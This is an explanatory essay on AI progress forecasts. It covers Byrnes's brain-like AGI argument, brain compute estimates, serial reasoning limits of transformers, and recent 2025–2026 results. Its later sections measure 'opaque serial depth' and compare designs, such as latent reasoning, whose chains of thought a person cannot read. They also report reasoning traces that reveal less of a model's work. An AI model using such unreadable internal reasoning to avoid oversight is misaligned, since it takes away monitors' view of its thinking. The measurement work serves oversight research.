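Byrnes expects that kind of AI. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts with random connections. Without modification, this design lets people learn to see, speak, farm, write software and fly to the moon. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories about what the six layers do. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that did everything the cortex does, and existing simulations fall far short of that. He concludes that there must be a powerful way of learning that nobody has yet worked out.

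He also argues that the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, which comes to less than 800 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't list them one by one. It can only hold rules for growing a brain that then learns.

The genome's small size is good evidence that human intelligence comes mostly from learning, but weaker evidence that the rules for learning are simple. The genome should be compared with the code that trains a language model, not the finished model, and that code is also tiny compared with what it produces. Printed as text, the genome's 800 megabytes would fill hundreds of thousands of pages. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, but that part still has room for many separate tricks. Greenblatt thinks the brain looks much more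 complicated than a language model.

Researchers also disagree about which part of the brain has the ingredient that AI is missing. Some who have modelled the brain think the cortex builds a predictive model of the world, roughly as language models do, and that language models mainly lack an equivalent of the deeper regions that help people choose what to do. If they are right, developers might add the missing part to existing models, and progress would continue from the level those models had reached.

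The brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible with far less energy and data than AI now uses. A brain runs on about 25 watts. A young adult has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, whereas some language models train on trillions of tokens. Byrnes also infers from the differences between people that there is plenty of room for improvement, since whatever makes geniuses so much more capable than other people could presumably go further. An AI could have more neurons, run faster, care more about ideas than gossip, and share what it learned with its copies.

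### Byrnes's forecast

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes forecasts that brain-like AGI will go very quickly from seeming irrelevant, with a few enthusiasts and perhaps some niche uses, to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this step to take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years, possibly less than a week.

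Training such a system from scratch might take many months on one gaming GPU (graphics chip), so Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of people and organisations worldwide could afford to do this, and governments that monitored only giant data centres would miss most of them. Testing would also be difficult, because an AI that never stops learning might fail a test one day and work out how to pass it later.

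None of this requires AI speeding up AI research. Byrnes thinks that by the time such an AI is good enough to improve itself, it will already be good at everything else, and the critical step will be over.

The brain can't tell us when anyone will find its method. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years" and admits that nobody knows. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes an estimate from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance of waiting at least t more years is

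T / (T + t)

The design behind language models was nine years old when the essay appeared, so the formula gave a 50 percent chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, it gave a 50 percent chance within 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five. The formula uses only how long people have been waiting, so it is a starting point for people who know nothing else about AI. It does show that assuming a wait of decades is no safer than assuming a wait of a few years.

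Progress on today's models gives mixed evidence about how hard the search will be. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that, apart from the original design with well-chosen settings, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He argues that most other gains come from fixing problems specific to language models, such as their dependence on huge amounts of data, and that brain-like AGI would not need the same long series of fixes. But if thousands of well-paid researchers found less than a tenfold improvement in about eight years, a thousandfold one may be very hard to find, though Byrnes would say they were looking in the wrong place.

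The existence of a finished brain doesn't show that half of its design would be useless. AI Impacts points out that if much greater intelligence is possible, people are an example of a lesser version that works. We also reached human-level intelligence without quickly going on to something far better, though the usual explanation is that a brain can't simply add hardware.

Byrnes answers that brain-like AGI can't gain human abilities by imitating people, so its early versions will look poor. A language model that has never seen grammatical language won't start producing it, but deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn created one, now known as Nicaraguan Sign Language. To Byrnes, this illustrates that brains don't learn mainly by imitation. Greenblatt replies that developers could still train such a system on an enormous amount of human work, even though brains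 don't learn that way. This would make it useful earlier and with less real understanding. Their disagreement is about engineering, and studying the brain won't settle it unless someone works out the brain's learning algorithm.

The argument also leaves open whether language models will get far beyond human ability first. Byrnes wrote that they never would, and that the world would find out "quite soon". He thought that because they learn by imitation, they would reach a ceiling at existing human knowledge, and it was unclear how to make them much better after that. The next month, language models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Since then they have learned to complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours and to write working attacks overnight, and AI has helped to solve open problems in mathematics. Those solutions are new knowledge, so the ceiling is higher than Byrnes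 thought, at least in mathematics.

His own, harder test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for a business plan. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence against a general ceiling on what language models can discover, but weaker evidence that they will learn to run companies.

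If language models get there first, a later discovery of the brain's method would probably be a smaller jump, because the same gain equals fewer years of progress when the earlier trend is steep. Byrnes doubts that this would make people much safer. Even if progress came in three or five steps instead of one, he thinks at least one step would be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything before it. That may be true, but it depends on how large the steps are, which is what people disagree about.

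### How much computing does a brain do?

Byrnes's claim about the gaming GPU depends on how much computation the brain performs. In a 2020 report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared several ways to estimate this, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons and scaling up from computer models of the retina. Many of his estimates fell between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. He thought that 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain with the right software, and he put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent.

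Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so these figures are easy to convert into a lifetime of thinking. The table compares them with the training of GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly in 2022.

| Operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Compared with training GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 1/2,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 1/20 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 50,000 times |

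Byrnes's guess of a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10^22 operations, is near the low end of this range. Ten data-centre chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take a little over three weeks to do that many. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach even the last figure in the table about seven years after GPT-4.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 to using such numbers to forecast when AI will reach human level. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so knowing how much one needs helps very little in estimating how much the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already tried this kind of forecast in 1988, when he put the brain at about 10^13 operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed by then, but nobody knew what software to run on them.

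Yudkowsky was criticizing a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, which combined Carlsmith's estimates with assumptions about training, spending and software efficiency. The efficiency assumption greatly affects the result. If efficiency doubles every two and a half years, a given amount of hardware does 16 times as much after a decade, but if it triples every year, it does about 59,000 times as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* discusses how Cotra chose her figure, which came from the only study of the question at the time.

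The objection is convincing about dates. An estimate of the brain's computation can suggest when hardware will be powerful enough, but not when anyone will know how to use it. For the same reason, the estimate can't show by itself that progress will jump.

The amount of computation the brain does affects how large a jump could be if AI is missing an important method. If the low estimates are right and someone finds the brain's method, training the first version would take no more computation than GPT-4 did in 2022, even if it wasted 999 of every 1,000 operations. Companies could then immediately train much larger versions or run huge numbers of copies. If the high estimates are right, the first version would strain the largest data centres, and its developers would have to wait for more chips before they could improve it much. Carlsmith's range includes both cases.

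## How brains and language models reason in sequence

Yudkowsky objected to comparing brains and computers by operations per second because they use those operations so differently. One large difference is in sequential reasoning, where each step depends on the result of the one before. Operations per second doesn't capture this difference, since two systems can perform the same number even if only one can build long chains of them. Some critics think the difference makes the brain a poor guide to jumps in AI progress.

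### Why more workers don't always help

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Sudoku, in which a player fills a 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each number from 1 to 9. In an easy puzzle, the printed numbers settle many of the blanks separately, so ten people could fill one blank each in about the time one person needs for a single blank. In a hard puzzle, each blank can be filled only after the one before it, so nine of the ten people would have nothing to do. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding workers speeds up only the pile.

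Work is parallel if many processors can do it at once, and serial if its steps have to be done in order. In principle, enough processors could solve a Sudoku without a long chain of steps by testing every way of filling the grid at once. But a grid with 50 blanks has 9^50 possible fillings, or about 5 × 10^47. A problem therefore counts as serial if every way of avoiding the long chain of steps needs an impossibly large number of processors.

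Some problems are less serial than they look. Suppose every town has a signpost to one other town. A traveller who wants to know where 1,024 signposts in a row lead must make 1,024 trips. Now suppose each town also has a clerk, and all the clerks can work at the same time. In the first round, each clerk asks the clerk in the next town where that town's signpost points, and so learns which town is two steps away. In the second round, each clerk asks the clerk two steps away and learns which town is four steps away. After ten rounds, every clerk knows which town is 1,024 steps away. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the journey, but doubling the journey adds only one round.

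Whether a problem has to be worked through in order also depends on what someone wants to know. Liu and colleagues' companion page to *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of balls bouncing in a box. A formula can give the position of a single ball at any future time. With five balls, each collision depends on the earlier ones, so a computer has to work through them in order. But a physicist who only wants the temperature or pressure of a gas can ignore the individual collisions.

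Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems need more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation won't be enough. They accept that many particular cases of a serial problem have shortcuts, and that a rough answer is often good enough. Much of learning consists of finding such shortcuts. For example, a chess master may immediately see a move that a beginner would have to work out.

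### One token at a time

When a language model with 100 layers works on a hard Sudoku, each layer adjusts the list of numbers that represents the latest token. A layer does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so every token gets 100 layer steps, however hard the problem is.

Suppose each deduction about a blank takes ten layers. With 100 layers, the model can then make ten deductions in a row in one forward pass. If the puzzle needs 50 in a row, the model can't finish in one pass and would have to guess. But if it writes down the tenth deduction, it can read that deduction at the first layer of the next pass and use all 100 layers to continue from there.

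The model can also reuse some of its earlier work without writing it down. Attention heads let each layer use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens. A result from layer 70 of one pass is available to layers 71 to 100 of later passes, which is enough for three more deductions. Layers 1 to 70 of those passes can receive it only through the token that the model wrote. A chain of reasoning that stays inside the model therefore can't be longer than 100 layers, however many passes follow. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that in a standard transformer (the design behind most language models) written text is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones.

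A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens allows up to 100,000 layer steps in a row without making the model larger, but only if the tokens build on one another. A model that writes ten short answers separately and takes a majority vote uses as many forward passes as a model that writes one answer ten times as long, but its longest chain of steps is only a tenth as long. Liu and colleagues' companion page cites work by Aggarwal and Welleck in which a single long chain of thought did better than a vote among short ones with the same total number of tokens.

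A model doesn't always use the extra steps well. Liu and colleagues think that language models learn both quick rules of thumb and slower, more general methods during pretraining, and fall back on the quick ones when they have too little room to reason. So a model that gives a wrong answer without working through the problem may have been capable of finding the right one.

### What mathematicians have proved

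Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, describe a single forward pass as a circuit. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each turn yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the final answer.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of simple processors, called gates, can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. The number of rounds is the circuit's depth. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, and a gate can have any number of inputs.

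*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC0. The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved some of the main results. A larger model of the same depth can do more at once, but it remains in TC0. These proofs assume the numbers inside the model have limited precision, as they do on real chips.

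Writing down intermediate steps can let a transformer solve more problems. In Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the gain depends on how many steps the model may write. If that number can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. With no limit on its chain of thought, a transformer can imitate any computer program by using the written tokens to track the program's state and memory and carrying out the next step in each pass.

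These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. They also don't prove that written steps are necessary, because nobody has proved that P contains any problem outside TC0.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A transformer of fixed depth and limited precision solves only problems in TC0 | Proved |
| With enough written steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P | Proved |
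| Fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size can't compute parity without majority gates | Proved |
| Some problems in P are outside TC0 | Conjectured |
| Some problems in P are outside TC, which allows depth to grow slowly | Conjectured |

Computing parity means deciding whether the number of yes inputs is odd. Miklós Ajtai and others proved in the 1980s that fixed-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do this unless the number of gates grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length. Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, put a later version of the proof into a form a computer can check. Majority gates make parity easy, and no one has found a comparable proof for circuits that have them. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls finding one a central open problem and notes that no strong limits are known even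 for circuits three gates deep.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that two classes called VP and VNP are different, a major result about circuits that only add and multiply. The proof didn't settle the question either. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on a blog about the field, explains that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional classes, since circuits of this kind may be much weaker than ordinary ones.

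Most theorists nevertheless believe both conjectures. The class TC is like TC0 except that its depth can grow slowly, roughly as the number of rounds grew in the signpost example. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a closely related problem, deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Under standard assumptions, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it in a single pass for networks of every size. Liu and colleagues go further, calling such transformers "provably incapable" of solving serial problems in general, such as predicting many colliding particles. For colliding particles, this holds only if TC is smaller than P, which their companion page acknowledges is believed but not proven.

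The conjectures concern what happens as problems grow without limit, so even if they are true, they don't determine the problem size at which a 100-layer model will fail. If such a model used five layers for each round of the signpost method, it could run 20 rounds, which would let it look about a million towns ahead. A fixed depth may be enough for many everyday tasks.

### How the brain does it

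A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, while a computer chip can do millions of operations one after another in that time. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people do complicated things, such as recognising an object, in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore do them in fewer than about a hundred steps. It can do so much in so few steps because billions of neurons work at once. At ten milliseconds a step, the brain can take about a hundred steps a second, each depending on the one before.

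Recognising a face is a little like a forward pass, since both do a huge amount in parallel and not much in sequence. But the brain doesn't have a last layer at which it must stop. Neurons in the cortex excite neighbours that send signals back to them. When one area of the cortex sends signals to another, the second usually sends signals back. The cortex also exchanges signals with deeper regions, such as the thalamus. A partial result can therefore return to the parts of the brain that produced it and affect them, without first becoming a word.

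Someone who thinks silently for a minute can take about 6,000 dependent steps before saying or writing anything, while a 100-layer model has to produce a token after every 100 steps. People also use something like a chain of thought when they talk to themselves or write on paper, partly because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. But they can think without words too, as when they rotate a shape in their imagination or feel that an argument is wrong before they can say why.

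The brain also changes as it thinks. Connections between neurons can start to strengthen or weaken within minutes, so a mathematician who has spent a month on a problem comes back to it with a slightly different brain. A language model's parameters normally stay the same while it answers. Everything it works out has to remain in the text, in the internal results stored for that text, or in notes it can look up later. The model can use a method it has just read about, which is a kind of learning, but the method doesn't become part of the model unless developers train the model further.

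### Comparing the speeds

If a model has 100 layers and produces 50 tokens a second, it performs 5,000 dependent layer steps a second, 50 times the brain's hundred or so. But only the chosen token gets back to the first layer after each pass, and it carries very little information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an example model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most log2(151,936), or about 17 bits, as much information as 17 answers to yes-or-no questions. The list of numbers inside the same model has 2,048 entries. At 16 bits each, it holds almost 33,000 bits, about 1,900 times as much as the token.

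| | Language model | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps a second | 5,000 layer steps | About 100 neuron steps |
| Longest chain without words | 100 layer steps | No fixed limit |
| What gets back to an earlier stage | One token, at most 17 bits | The activity of many neurons |
| Lasting changes while thinking | None to the parameters | Connections change strength |

It would be a mistake to conclude that the model thinks 50 times as fast as a person. A layer step and a neuron step are different things, and even for the model alone the number depends on what counts as a step. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the number of simple operations in sequence within each layer as roughly

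4 × log2(length of the list) + log2(length of the text) + 17

For a list of 2,048 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 44 + 17 + 17 = 78. The same model therefore takes 50 steps a second if each token counts as a step, 5,000 if each layer does and 390,000 if each simple operation does. A neuron's step can be split up too, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others in ways that a single addition doesn't capture.

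Many of the steps also contribute little to the reasoning. A model runs through all its layers to produce a comma, just as it does to produce the answer to a sum. The number of steps per second depends on the hardware. On chips twice as fast, the same model runs 10,000 layer steps a second, but solving the problem still takes the same number of steps.

The 17 bits a token can carry are also a poor measure of thought. A chess player may think for half an hour and then announce one of about 30 legal moves, which conveys only about 5 bits. Likewise, a single token can result from a great deal of computation, and the model can use what its parameters store to recover much of what the token implies. Higher layers can also use the internal results of earlier passes directly, so the 17-bit limit applies only to what reaches the bottom layer. At 50 tokens a second, the limit is about 860 bits a second,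 though most text carries much less because each token is partly predictable from the ones before it. For example, a token that had a probability of one half conveys 1 bit.

### Designs with internal loops

Researchers have built several kinds of artificial neural network that can continue their reasoning without writing, so this difference from the brain isn't inherent to such networks. A looped transformer runs its numbers through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. In a recurrent network, a layer can pass its result to the same layer at the next token, so a chain of steps can grow longer as the text does.

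In latent reasoning, as in Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds its final list of numbers back into the first layer in place of a token. This avoids reducing the list to the 17 bits that a token can carry. The table shows the longest chain that each design allows without readable text, for a model with 100 layers and 1,000 tokens or internal reasoning steps.

| Design | Longest chain without readable text |
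|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 layer steps |
| Looped transformer, four rounds per token | 400 |
| Recurrent network | About 1,100 |
| Latent reasoning | 100,000 |

The last figure equals the number of layer steps an ordinary transformer gets from 1,000 tokens of chain of thought, so latent reasoning doesn't have to make the total chain longer. It lets much more information pass from one step to the next, but makes the steps unreadable.

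Developers have had good reasons to prefer ordinary transformers. The text already exists during pretraining, so a computer can process thousands of tokens at once. Much of this advantage disappears if each step depends on the internal result of the previous one. Liu and colleagues add that recurrence and great depth tend to make networks harder to train.

Repeating a computation also doesn't guarantee deeper reasoning. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start with random noise and refine the whole output over hundreds of rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that if each round uses a network in TC0, the whole process usually stays in TC0, even with unlimited rounds, because after a limited number of rounds, further ones barely change the output. They note on a companion page that the proof has a gap and doesn't cover cases where the complexity of the data grows with the size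 of the problem. But the result fits an experiment with Sudoku, in which standard diffusion models produced plausible grids that broke the rules. Other versions, which first filled in the squares they predicted with the most confidence, solved the puzzles reliably.

### Measuring the steps that leave no text

Counting layers is a crude way to compare these designs, because researchers don't always agree on what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through anything a person could read. They break the computation into simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers as input. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their totals. The depth of the whole network is the smallest number of steps in which a circuit of reasonable size could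 compute the same thing.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so the researchers calculate an upper limit from a circuit they can construct. For Google's Gemma 3 models, reading as much text as each can handle, they found these limits:

| Model | Parameters | Greatest possible depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
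| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds even less depth, 8 steps for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a version of this measure with a more precise rule for what counts as readable. They found that depth has grown slowly in models with public parameters. According to Redwood Research, where they work, no such model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have made chains of reasoning longer mainly by having models write more.

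The measure gives the number of steps a model could take, which may be far more than it uses. It also depends on a judgement about which parts of the computation are readable, and it can count steps that hardly matter. Redwood Research considers the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro an example of this last problem, because the extra depth comes from long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. Redwood takes the high figure for Kimi-K3 more seriously, because that model's design does allow longer chains of internal computation.

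The depths of the leading closed models are unknown. Redwood Research would be surprised if any of them that reasons in text had a depth more than twice the 17,000 limit. But it notes that the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra shows much less of what the model is doing than the reasoning of earlier OpenAI models did. The cause is unclear, but it may be a design with greater internal depth.

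## Whether different sequential reasoning makes brain comparisons uninformative

In early 2025 Rafael Harth, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that people and language models reason in sequence so differently that comparisons with the brain can't show whether AI progress will jump. He also expected AGI to be more than ten years away. Events since then have made that forecast less plausible, but his argument about the brain is partly right.

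### Generating thoughts and judging them

*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (Harth, 2025) divides thinking into two parts. Thought generation is unconscious and produces the ideas that pop into a person's head. Thought assessment is conscious and deliberate, as when someone mulls over an idea and slowly realises it was worse than it seemed. Harth thinks the brain has a separate component for each, while a language model has only a generator. He compares a model to a clever, well-read person who says the first thing that comes to mind.

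This was his answer to the claim that AI would go from the village idiot to Einstein in very little time. He accepts that models went within a few years from worse than people to better at generating thoughts. But he expects diminishing gains in overall ability if models only get better at generating thoughts, because sequential reasoning also requires assessing them.

His example is a puzzle in which seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Four cards in a row each have two neighbours with matching numbers, and the other three each have neighbours with different numbers. The task is to find numbers that meet these conditions.

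Seven 0s fail because every card would have matching neighbours. Six 0s and a different number also fail, because the different card has a 0 on each side and becomes a fifth card with matching neighbours. If the cards are numbered 1 to 7 and cards 2 to 5 are the four with matching neighbours, then cards 1, 3 and 5 must be equal (because of cards 2 and 4), and so must cards 2, 4 and 6 (because of cards 3 and 5). Card 7 must then differ from both numbers already in use, so one answer is 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. Few people could see this at once, but many could work it out, because each deduction makes the next one easier.

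In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed immediately and got the puzzle wrong. After an update that June, it tried to write out its reasoning and was occasionally right. By early 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was checking its conclusions and starting again when they failed. It still gave a wrong answer, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, solved the puzzle. Harth tried most models only once or twice, so these results are anecdotal.

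Harth concluded that a generator can reason in sequence by writing out its steps, but that models had only just begun to do this. He guessed that the best ones could take about four steps in a row, though he admitted the number was arbitrary. In his view, an AI would count as AGI only if it could outdo what a smart person can figure out in ten years. He expected reaching that level to take more than ten years, perhaps 15, even if everything went smoothly. He saw no reason to expect a jump that would get there sooner, because "comparisons to the brain are just not informative".

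He allowed for two exceptions. Sequential reasoning might be a single trick, in which case models could go from four steps to a thousand in two years. Somebody might also build a more brain-like AGI, and his argument would then no longer apply.

### What remains without the brain

If Harth is right about the difference, the fact that similar brains have achieved very different things is no longer a reason to expect a jump in AI progress. One reason to expect language models to stall also fails, because if models reach their conclusions differently from brains, their lack of a brain-like assessor doesn't tell us how capable they can become. Harth recognised that nobody knew whether models could do the same work without one, but his forecast assumed that they couldn't do it soon.

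Without brain comparisons, forecasters have to rely on how often technologies jump and how fast AI has been improving. The historical base rates make a large jump unlikely, but they don't show how fast ordinary progress will be. Harth's forecast of that speed was weak. He thought models might gain reliable steps at a roughly constant rate, but METR soon found that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling.

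Going from one hour of work to ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, takes a little over 14 doublings. That would take about eight years at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, or about four years at the more recent estimate of three and a half months. Nobody knows whether either trend would last that long, or whether it applies to ten years of research as well as to software. But a forecast of more than ten years requires progress to be slower than either trend, and if comparisons with the brain are uninformative, they give no reason to expect that.

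Different mechanisms can also face the same difficulties. Birds and aeroplanes fly in different ways, but both need more power to carry more weight. Likewise, a Sudoku that requires 50 deductions in a row is a long task for both a person and a model.

Researchers have looked for such shared demands by comparing how long people take over a question with how many tokens a reasoning model writes about it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used questions about which explanation best fits some facts. The association between human time and model tokens was highly significant for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, even after the researchers removed the effect of question length, since longer questions take longer to read. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which used dilemmas in content moderation, notes that systems with different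 internals can divide their effort in similar ways if each adapts to the task. It also warns that a correlation doesn't show that people and models use the same algorithm.

Model effort doesn't always match human effort. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general link between the two, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about the items that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models didn't change how closely their effort followed people's. Human effort is therefore a rough guide to what some tasks demand, but not to how a model meets those demands.

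Harth's two-part model of the brain is also thinly supported. He himself calls its foundation shaky and thinks a proper defence would take more than 20,000 words. His main evidence is that language models make mistakes like those of people who aren't concentrating. But a brain that used the same circuits to produce ideas and then judge them would also make those mistakes whenever it skipped the judging. The resemblance is therefore good evidence that checking matters, but much weaker evidence that checking needs its own circuits.

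### How checking lengthens a chain

A chain of reasoning is like the answers that count only if every token is right. If each step is right with probability p, all n steps are right with probability p^n, which falls to one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If p is 0.9, this is about 7 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks.

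Now suppose the model checks every step, catches 90 percent of its mistakes, and tries again whenever it finds one. Out of 100 attempts, 90 are right, 9 are wrong and caught, and 1 is wrong but missed. The model redoes the 9 it caught, so 90 out of every 91 steps it keeps are right. The chain now has an even chance of lasting about 63 steps. This takes only about 10 percent more attempts, plus the extra work of checking.

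| Share of mistakes caught | Kept steps that are right | Steps with an even chance of success | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 7 | Almost never |
| 50% | 94.7% | 13 | 0.4% |
| 80% | 97.8% | 32 | 11% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 63 | 33% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 125 | 57% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 624 | 89% |

The generator is equally good in every row. Halving the number of missed mistakes roughly doubles the length of the chain, so steady progress in checking can make the length grow exponentially without a jump. Someone who tested only 100-step tasks might still think the ability had appeared suddenly.

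The example assumes that checking never rejects a correct step. If it rejected half of the correct steps, the chain of 63 would shrink to about 32, and the model would need about twice as many attempts.

It also assumes that errors are independent, even when the model retries the same step. This is harder to defend, because a model that misunderstands something may make the same mistake and approve it every time. If that happens on one step in a hundred, the chain has an even chance of failing within 69 steps, even if the model catches all its other mistakes.

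Sinha and colleagues found that errors do depend on one another. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Even the best of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, got the first step right almost every time but had usually made a mistake within 15 turns. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not make more mistakes after seeing wrong totals.

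Errors on realistic tasks are harder to study. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord later concluded instead that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

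Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data can't establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of failing at each step of an easy task and a 50 percent chance at each step of a hard one, and half the tasks are easy. The overall failure rate falls from 27.5 percent on the first step to 20.5 percent on the second, even though the rate for each task stays the same, because most of the runs that survive the first step are on easy tasks.

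Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps, apparently in large part because the prompts contained longer lists. So the formula probably overestimates the accuracy of long chains, at least for these models.

### Sequential reasoning since 2025

Harth's forecast could still come true, since it runs to 2035 and beyond. But it relied on progress being slow, and progress hasn't been slow in areas where computers can check the results.

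Sinha and colleagues also asked models to add up the values of many words in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet was next with 432. These steps are much easier than the ones Harth had in mind, because the researchers supplied the plan, and he thinks breaking a problem into steps is usually the hardest part. R1 was also already available when he guessed four. Still, the difference between V3 and R1 illustrates how much a generator can gain from learning to reason at length.

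Software is a better test because the model has to plan. AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports success on far larger software engineering projects whose results are easy to check.

This progress has surprised even people who follow it closely. In January, a METR researcher made predictions for 2026. A month later, the same researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the ones about software already felt much too conservative. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, over three months, one of the group's forecasters moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading AI company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

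Mathematicians were even more surprised. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls expecting in January that a proof would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI released one in October.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. As recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

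These forecasts were badly wrong, but progress can surprise forecasters without jumping. AI had settled a less famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May, and the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September. So lesser results did come first, though only by a few months. The ability also wasn't confined to one company. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic released its proof that VP and VNP are different, OpenAI released another.

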